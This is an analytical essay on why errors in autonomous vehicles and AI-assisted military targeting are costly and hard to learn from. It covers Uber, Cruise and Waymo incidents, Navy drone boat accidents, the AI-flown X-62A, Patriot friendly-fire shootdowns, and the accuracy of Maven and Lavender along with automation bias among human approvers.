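In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she was about to cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

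Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency, so that it wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. The wait delayed its response to real dangers and made it more dependent on its safety driver, who was looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers. Watching a car that nearly always drives itself is hard to do well, and in the example above, a driver who catches 90 mistakes out of 100 instead of 99 allows ten times as many crashes.

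By October 2023, Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, had removed its safety drivers. That month in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. Cruise said in its recall report that the car mistook the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor crash, but here it probably added to her injuries.

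Cruise ended driverless operations that month. The California State Assembly notes that Cruise lost its permits both to carry the public and to test without a driver. The reasons included bad driving and the state's accusation that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Teoh and colleagues think the two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes. A company may therefore have much less room for error than its overall crash rate suggests.

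### Tesla and other operators

Public data are not enough to tell whether Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues counted 38 crashes by driverless Cruise cars in 2023 that were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 16 for Waymo, but they did not have comparable mileage for Cruise.

The same problem affects the companies still operating. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies do not, so it's impossible to know how common their crashes are. This applies to Amazon-owned Zoox's robotaxis and Tesla's newer ones. Zoox had ten crashes in the IIHS sample that were possibly serious enough to report, but without its mileage, we can't tell whether that is a good record or a terrible one.

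Waymo has also stayed in a field that many other companies have left. Thirty-six companies have permits to test with a driver in California, down from a peak of 58, and the State Assembly describes Waymo as the only autonomous-vehicle company with a deployment permit. Companies leave for many reasons, including money. Still, Waymo's record shows that a developer can succeed at this but doesn't show that most will.

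### The freeway failures

Waymo's biggest setback of 2026 was a series of incidents that, according to the company, involved no crashes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions in April and May when Waymo's cars drove into construction zones on freeways. Six were in Phoenix, where the cars passed ramp-closure signs. The other seven happened on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software either did not recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Seven cars making the same mistake on one day is an example of what Sparrow and colleagues call "coherent failures".

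Waymo restricted freeway driving and wrote new software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them. It began updating 3,871 cars on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and had finished the updates by 29 June.

Despite the fix, there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, a Waymo car also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

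California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, two of which are in California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed lanes, and the only remedy so far is keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerns obeying police officers who direct traffic at junctions. It followed a collision in which a car was following an officer's directions when something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

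Waymo's crash statistics would not have revealed the problem with closed lanes, even if they had included freeways. A car that speeds past a road crew without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes, so it slightly improves the crash rate. Regulators therefore also need to know about near misses, especially when the people at risk are standing in the road. The number of times the cars entered closed lanes per freeway mile would help, but Waymo doesn't publish freeway mileage separately.

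Waymo has gone back to an earlier stage of its process for freeways, testing there with specialists at the wheel (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Before California lifts the ban, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The state has given no date for a decision.

### Prevented or slowed down?

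Machine learning can succeed even where errors are costly. Mistakes by Waymo's cars can kill, yet on city streets the cars hurt people less often than human drivers do, according to both Waymo's own benchmark and the IIHS study. Doubts remain about deaths and freeways, but they don't overturn this result.

The evidence fits a weaker version of the argument much better, in which dangerous errors make progress slow and expensive and confine it to places where the developer can control the risk. Google began the project in 2009, and it took 11 years to offer driverless rides to the public. The difficulty of driving accounts for some of that time, but the freeway ban is fairly direct evidence that the danger matters too. Waymo says the incidents hurt nobody, yet it still lost access to freeways in five metropolitan areas. A company whose chatbot had made 11 harmless mistakes in six weeks would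 probably have kept it running while working on a fix.

The expense is harder to measure from safety records. Waymo has to pay to map a city and to have people sit in cars that mostly drive themselves. The developer of a film recommender never has these costs, and Waymo has to pay much of them again in each new city.

Driverless cars are still limited in where they can drive, but much less than they were. Waymo went from one city in 2020 to 14 by September 2026, and its injury rates stayed well below the human benchmark in each of the five areas where it has published a comparison. It could expand because it could map the streets beforehand, put a person at the wheel, stop the car when in doubt, and usually tell when something had gone wrong. The freeway incidents happened where some of these conditions were weaker, since a construction crew can change the road overnight and stopping in fast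 traffic is itself dangerous.

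## What has gone wrong in trials of unmanned vehicles?

Waymo could put a driver in every test car while its software was still unreliable, but a small drone boat has nobody on board to take over. The software being tested probably still has major bugs, as Haugh and colleagues warned, and there is no operator whose common sense could make up for them. The people most at risk are towboat captains, other members of the test team, and anyone passing by.

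### A rowing boat in Baltimore

In August 2024, an autonomous boat being tested in Baltimore hit and destroyed a rowing boat. The US Coast Guard reported in January 2026 that the autonomous boat was running with its collision avoidance switched off and a reduced crew of observers.

Both of these look like human decisions about how to run the test, and they could explain the collision without any software or communication fault. Testers can have good reasons to switch a function off, for example to study another one on its own, but the observers then have to catch every danger themselves. Suppose collision avoidance normally prevents 95% of possible collisions, and a full crew of observers prevents 95% of the rest. One in 400 still happens. With the software off, that rises to one in 20, and if a smaller crew prevents only 80%, it rises to one in five, which is 80 times the original rate.

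The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that programmes record any departure from its safety advice and give engineering reasons for it. Someone with the authority to accept the added risk should then approve the departure. This helps only if that person sees all the departures together, because someone who approves each one separately may assume the other safeguards are still in place.

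### A drone boat under tow

On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing drone boats out of a California harbour for a US Navy test. One of the drones suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* said that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". They did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command, and would not confirm what type of boat the drone was. Four unnamed people told Reuters that BlackSea Technologies had built it.

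Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), identifies the drone as a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, running software from the defence contractor L3Harris. Its autonomy mode was supposed to stay off until the craft was well out to sea. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that unlocked that mode. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee.

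Once in autonomy mode, the drone had to stay 80 metres away from all other objects. It could not do this while tied to another boat, so it sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. It then turned back and drove at the captain in the water, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his boat between them and a third boat picked the man up, ending an incident that had lasted three minutes.

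The human error was the message from the dock. The software fault, if Manson's account is right, was a rule that made sense in open water but was dangerous under tow. A person at the helm would have known not to flee from the towboat. Haugh and colleagues had warned that an enemy might disable an unmanned aircraft by repeatedly triggering its collision avoidance with false signs of nearby objects, and the towboat seems to have had a similar effect by accident.

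Communication between the drone and the people around it also failed. The towboat captain was closest to the danger but had no way to take control. Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. These changes would not by themselves stop a boat from pulling to free itself from its tow rope if the autonomy mode came on some other way.

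### One drone boat hits another

The Navy held another test off California the following month to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One of them stalled. While officials were trying to fix it, a second boat ran into its side, went over the deck and landed back in the water.

Video obtained by Reuters shows two drone boats colliding off California. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified them by their appearance as a drifting Corsair, made by Saronic, and a moving GARC. The video shows the GARC hitting a wave and rising out of the water just before the impact.

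The causes are much less certain. One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both this accident and the towing accident involved software failures and human error. The same person said communication broke down between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software meant to direct them. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

The GARC should have avoided the Corsair, whatever made it stall, since drifting boats are an ordinary hazard at sea. The GARC can run autonomously or by remote control, and neither report makes clear which it was doing, so its software may have missed the Corsair or a person may have been steering. Somebody could also have stopped the other boats as soon as one was in trouble.

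According to two unnamed people, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris worth almost $20 million after the collision. Reuters does not report that L3Harris's software caused the collision. The company declined to discuss the contract but said it stood behind the safety of its product.

Drone boats running software from another company, Anduril, also failed in a Navy exercise. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025, in an article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, that personnel were towing boats back to shore until nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that without an immediate correction there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". The newspaper saw the report, so this is better evidence than an anonymous complaint.

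None of these accounts traces an accident to a model that learned the wrong thing from data. They support the warning about losing the operator's common sense, but they aren't much evidence about machine learning in particular.

### Learned software in a fighter jet

Learned software has flown a much more dangerous machine, the X-62A, with more protection. The aircraft is a heavily modified F-16 belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, partly for the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The software went from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft in under three years, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

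AI agents had won all five of their simulated fights against human pilots. But Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) explains that those agents had not yet been trained to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. A manoeuvre that would destroy a real jet has no consequences in a simulator unless someone programs them in.

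For the real flights, two pilots in the cockpit monitored the aircraft, switched between agents, and could disengage the AI independently of its software. The team increased the risk gradually. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres. The two aircraft later flew at each other nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at up to 1,200 miles an hour.

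The official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the aircraft's "safety trip system" made such fast changes possible. One team could fly an agent, update it using the data, and fly the new version within hours.

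The X-62A tests limited the harm from errors as Waymo did, by having people aboard who could take over. An agent's mistake would probably lead to a disengagement and a software change rather than a crash, so the team could keep learning. A person in the vehicle does not guarantee safety, since Uber's test car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver was at the wheel. But the X-62A had two pilots with a specific job to do, and the Air Force did not rely on them alone.

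Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but by the exact form of the rule of three, 21 flights without a takeover would still be compatible with needing one on about 13% of flights. That limit assumes the software stayed the same, but it was changing constantly. Officials declined to tell reporters how often the X-62A won. They said the purpose was to show that they could test such software safely, and the flights are good evidence for that narrower claim.

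### A crash after takeoff

Engineers can test software for uncrewed aircraft on a crewed one, but this can't reveal every fault in the aircraft that will eventually use it. General Atomics is developing the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter, for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which aims to produce drones that fly alongside crewed jets. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

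General Atomics' standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but it was for long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A had a new autopilot designed for a fighter, and the company's president said it had made only about 43 flights (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Even 43 flawless flights would leave a crash rate of about 7% possible. The old autopilot's long record does little to lower that figure, because the new one was doing a different job.

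As with the boats, there is no sign that machine learning caused the crash. It was also far less disruptive than the 2023 San Francisco crash, after which Cruise lost its permits to run driverless cars in California. General Atomics changed the software, the Air Force reviewed the change, and flights resumed on 21 May, about six weeks after the crash. Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, defending a policy of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", meaning that he would rather lose an aircraft in a desert test than discover the fault in combat. The Air Force was also testing a competing aircraft from Anduril, and an exercise with that aircraft continued during the same week.

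Trials have since become more ambitious. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that in November 2026 uncrewed combat aircraft flew in formation and carried out long-range air-combat tactics using Shield AI's Hivemind software. The following month, Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reported that a YFQ-42 had launched an air-to-air missile in a test.

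Naval drones have also moved closer to combat. Manson writes that in mid-2025, the people behind Replicator, the Pentagon programme that was buying the boats, were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel. A year later, the Navy used a GARC in a live-fire training exercise for the first time (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). Seck (2026) reported in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* that a larger drone vessel deployed for the first time in October. A Corsair, the model that apparently stalled in the 2025 test, has rescued a downed F-16 pilot near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Altman (2026) in *Navy’s Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*.

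The 2025 accidents didn't stop this work. Each of these events shows that a vehicle can do a particular task, but nobody outside the programmes can tell how reliably without knowing the number of attempts and failures.

### Expendable vehicles

If a vehicle is cheap and nobody is near it, its developers can learn by crashing it. Some drones are designed to destroy themselves when they hit a target, so the buyer already expects to lose them. Reuters puts the price of a typical Ukrainian drone boat at close to $250,000, and that of the more autonomous American boats at up to a few million dollars. With $10 million of equipment to lose, a developer could wreck 40 boats at the Ukrainian price, but only five at $2 million each. But the Ukrainian boats are mostly remote-controlled, so their success in the Black Sea is more evidence that cheap boats work than that autonomous software does.

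After crashes of its Altius drones, Anduril called test failures a "natural – and intentional" part of development. The company said the drones had flown more than 2,000 hours, but Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed, so the hours don't give a failure rate. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records the crashes as a hazard because they had not directly harmed anyone but similar failures in combat could.

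Anduril's argument is correct but incomplete. A crash on an empty range can be a cheap way to find a fault, provided that engineers recover enough data to learn what caused it. But a cheap vehicle can still hurt people, so for learning by trial and error, an empty range matters more than a low price. Suppose a $250,000 boat goes out of control near other people and is wrecked, with a one-in-20 chance of killing someone, and planners count a death as a loss of $10 million. The expected loss is $750,000, two-thirds of it from the possible death. Making the boat ten times cheaper reduces this only to $525,000, whereas moving everyone out of reach reduces it to $250,000.

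It's hard to keep people away from a vehicle that can travel far in the wrong direction, particularly on water the public also uses. On 10 August 2024, an autonomous vessel hit a 45-foot pleasure boat off Monroe, Michigan, and the two had to be towed ashore stuck together. The incident note from NOAA, the American ocean agency (2024), does not describe this as a trial, but a test vehicle that strayed into the same waters would pose the same danger.

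The test team can't always stay away from the vehicles, because someone has to launch, tow and recover them. Even a cheap strike drone could kill its launch crew if it turned back towards them. Testers can reduce this danger by leaving out the explosives, but in combat the drone has to carry them and may have to start its mission among friendly troops.

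## Why are errors in military targeting costly and hard to learn from?

Targeting errors can kill people without anyone learning how to prevent similar errors, because the mistake may not be visible. A missile that hits the wrong truck may look just like one that hits the right truck, and the people who could explain the difference may be dead. When one drone boat hits another in a trial, by contrast, everyone watching can see that something has gone wrong.

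### From sensor to strike

A targeting decision has roughly five steps. Suppose a drone is filming a road near the front. Software or an analyst detects an object in the picture, then classifies it as, say, a truck. Identification settles whose truck it is and whether it is a lawful target. Someone approves the attack, and a weapon engages the truck. Each step has its own errors, which harm different people:

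| Step | Example of an error | Who is likely to suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Missing a missile launcher under trees | The troops it fires at |
| Classify | Taking a hospital tower for a launcher | Patients and staff |
| Identify | Taking a friendly jet for an enemy missile | The aircrew |
| Approve | Accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice | Civilians, friendly forces or troops left exposed |
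| Engage | Hitting something other than the chosen target | Whoever is nearby |

Errors build up over the steps of targeting. If detection, classification and identification are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

Identification is often the hardest part of targeting. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a "flash-card" test of naming vehicles in pictures covers much less than what a person does when deciding why something should be a target. For example, a truck full of shells can look the same from above as a truck full of vegetables.

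The person who approves an attack mostly sees what the earlier steps have passed on. They may notice that a supposed launcher is a hospital tower, but they can't notice a real launcher that the earlier steps missed, because it never appears on their list.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The hazard is older than machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which find aircraft and missiles by radar and fire missiles at them, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The Patriot's software classified what the radar found by rules that engineers had written, not by patterns learned from examples.

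The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains the first shootdown. On 22 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Engineers had written the Patriot's criteria to cover the many such missiles available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

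The battery sent the aircraft an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its transponder had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second kind of challenge. Some of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

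After this, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed. Radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the missile destroyed the aircraft.

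The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, pointed to the number of friendly aircraft in the sky. Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. With about 60 Patriot units watching, there were possibly millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

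The Patriot's rate of friendly fire looks low when measured against sorties and high when measured against engagements. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. But American Patriot units made only 11 engagements, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. The system also did its main job of missile defense well. The board judged eight of the nine engagements against missiles successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces.

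The Army had received warnings. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that the software misclassified what it tracked in a series of operational tests. Later software did not fully fix the problem, and training did not cover it. The board added that the electronic challenge system had performed poorly in many exercises. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track other aircraft.

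The Patriot case shows that serious targeting errors can happen without machine learning, and that armies can fail to act on feedback even when they have it. A learned model would probably have been harder to fix, though, because engineers would have had no written criteria to tighten for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile.

### Maven's accuracy

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, brought machine learning into American targeting. Its first models searched drone footage for people and vehicles. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, now combines such detections with many other kinds of data and helps people choose targets.

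The published accuracy figures are mostly old and hard to compare. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, gives about 80% for people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. In later tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

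The first two figures can both be true. Suppose some footage contains 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also reports 100 that aren't there. It has found 80% of the vehicles, yet 56% of its detections are wrong. A commander given a single "accuracy" figure can't tell which of these it measures.

Accuracy also depends on location. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. These figures are all weak evidence of Maven's accuracy in 2026, after years of changes. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from NGA, the American agency that took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, claims "high accuracy", but commanders would need error rates for stated conditions.

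The scale of Maven's use is better documented than its accuracy. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces used Maven to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. An error rate of 1% would have meant 130 mistaken targets. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

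A Ukrainian drone developer said the strike that hit a school in Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). This is an outsider's opinion and doesn't establish that AI selected the school.

### Lavender and Ukrainian drones

Israel's Lavender system identifies people rather than objects. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. They also reported that a check of several hundred cases had found the system right about 90% of the time, and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target. If that accuracy rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake.

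The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) accepts that Israel has used Lavender to generate targeting recommendations. But the paper says early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Lavender's use in targeting is therefore fairly well established, but its error rate and the time spent on checks remain disputed. The 90% figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct, since people can disagree about whether someone with loose ties to an armed group belongs to it.

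There is even less public evidence about target recognition on Ukrainian drones. On many of them, a pilot picks the target on a screen, and software steers the drone towards it if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. That would be a large military advantage, but a success rate doesn't measure how often the software or the pilot chose the wrong target.

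### What makes targeting harder to learn than driving

After a military strike, the attacker may never learn who was there, whereas when a Waymo car hits something, its sensors record the crash and somebody usually reports it.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) gives an example from 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

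If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. An engineer who used the raid to score the detector would record a success, and training on that score would not help protect labourers in future raids.

Armed forces also learn about some errors more readily than others. Investigators of the Tornado's loss had its wreckage, its data recorder, and witnesses from both countries. Troops may find out about a missed launcher when it fires at them. But if a strike kills civilians in territory the attacker doesn't control, there may be no investigation on the ground. And when a target is rejected, nobody learns what would have happened if it had been attacked. A developer who learns only from known errors may therefore make the system better at protecting its own side than at protecting civilians. In the earlier formula, the cost of each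 error, *c*, is high, and the share of errors that anyone recognises, *q*, is low and uneven.

Opponents make this worse by deliberately disguising themselves, whereas a construction crew that confuses a driverless car does so by accident. An enemy who sees that drones keep hitting military trucks can move shells in civilian vans, so the system's success may make its training data out of date. Combining several kinds of sensor should help, since a decoy then has to look right and give off the right heat or radio signals. But Jatho and Kroll warn that each added sensor is another input the enemy can manipulate, and they consider it an open question whether the combination is harder to fool.

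Relevant data are scarce too. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Engineers can collect that many pictures of ordinary trucks, but perhaps not of a new launcher that the enemy has used twice. The Patriot crews of 2003 faced nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. Even if they stopped all nine, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 28%, by the exact form of the rule of three. Waymo's cars, by comparison, drive more than 4 million miles a week.

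An analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that the Pentagon is not on course to develop the tools it needs to predict the effects of AI's combat decisions. It predicts that errors will be more frequent, and possibly more serious, when AI moves into a new field such as war.

The available data can quickly become useless. Maven's algorithms performed poorly in snow in Ukraine and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but its crews faced a few missiles and many friendly aircraft. An army can't choose where to start and when to expand, as Waymo could, because it has to fight where the war is. By the time it has collected enough local examples, the season or the enemy's equipment may have changed.

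### Does human approval solve the problem?

The usual answer to concerns about targeting errors is that a person still decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, who wrote during the Iran war that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) explains that requiring an operator to approve each attack gives them a chance to notice a fault and stop the weapon. A fully autonomous weapon with the same fault could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Approval helps even if the operator misses the first mistake, as long as they notice the fault before there are many more.

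An automated weapon's first mistake is hard for its operators to catch. The commanding general who asked for a review of the Patriot shootdowns described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, concludes that people are very poor at supervising automated weapons, because they must stay alert while almost nothing happens and still understand the situation well enough to overrule the machine. He considers an automated weapon with a badly trained crew effectively fully automated.

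Modern targeting is less boring but leaves even less time for each target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that adding language models had raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check was eroding. If 20 people each worked 12 hours a day, they would have about 14 minutes of one person's time per target for 1,000 targets, and less than three minutes for 5,000.

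One officer described quickly agreeing with Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That could mean that the officer had stopped thinking, or that the conclusions were obviously right. To find out which, testers would have to slip known errors into the list and count how many the officer accepted.

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found people make more errors from this bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the model may therefore help less than it seems to. If a model is wrong about 10% of targets and operators catch 80% of its mistakes, they miss errors on 2% of all targets. If the model's error rate falls to 3% but operators, having learned to trust it, catch only 30% of its mistakes, they miss errors on about 2.1%.

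Training seems to reduce over-reliance on algorithms. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets over-relied on the algorithm less often than 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test. This is hopeful, but the test was a survey that took about 12 minutes, and the cadets were not under fire. It shows that over-reliance varies between groups, but provides little evidence of how officers behave when they are tired and have already assessed hundreds of targets.

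People can also reject correct advice. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Jatho and Kroll instead emphasise that the system had given the airliner's old tracking number to a distant fighter, so when someone asked about that number, an operator correctly replied that it belonged to a descending fighter. On either account, telling crews to trust the machine less would not have prevented the accident.

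Officers approve targets late in the process. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that these systems shape the choices before a person sees them. An officer who looks only at the software's summary of a drone video will probably repeat any mistake in it. To check the software independently, the officer needs another source of information, enough time to use it, and a commander who won't punish them for saying no.

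### Would better recognition save civilians?

The case for AI in targeting starts with the serious errors people make without it. In 2021, an American drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. A tired analyst can miss a child at the edge of the screen, whereas software can examine every frame. In one early raid, Maven detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

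One member of the Maven team argued that the Kabul victims would have lived if Google employees' protests against their company's involvement had not delayed AI for drone footage. Another told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The 60% and 84% figures show that it can be, at least in those tests and with that version of the software. But models have improved a great deal since, and a current one could quite plausibly find civilians that an analyst misses.

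Better recognition might not reduce total civilian deaths. If it halves the deaths per strike but lets a military carry out three times as many strikes, deaths rise by half.

Somalia shows how hard it is to separate the effects. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises figures from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Recorded deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly two-thirds of the increase in deaths therefore came from the larger number of strikes, and the rest from more deaths per strike.

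Maven may not have caused either part. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the special operators there disconnected the software at first. Shabibi is right that the figures provide no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but they are also only weak evidence that it increased harm.

A convincing comparison would test analysts alone, software alone, and analysts using the software on the same recorded scenes, with the same time limits. Investigators would need to know who was present in each scene. The scenes would include unfamiliar terrain and decoys, and testers would count missed threats separately from civilians mistaken for targets. Some scenes could come from exercises with volunteers playing civilians, since real strikes with a known outcome are probably not typical.

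The test would then have to take place in the field, because software that does well on recordings may still lead commanders to strike more often. The military could randomly choose which of several similar units get the system first, while keeping the rules for strikes the same. Investigators from outside those units would examine a sample of strikes from both groups and report civilian deaths both per strike and in total. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends that units document AI flaws and users' mistakes as they already do other mishaps, which would supply some of the data. Outsiders can't currently make even a rough comparison, because the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms is still classified (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

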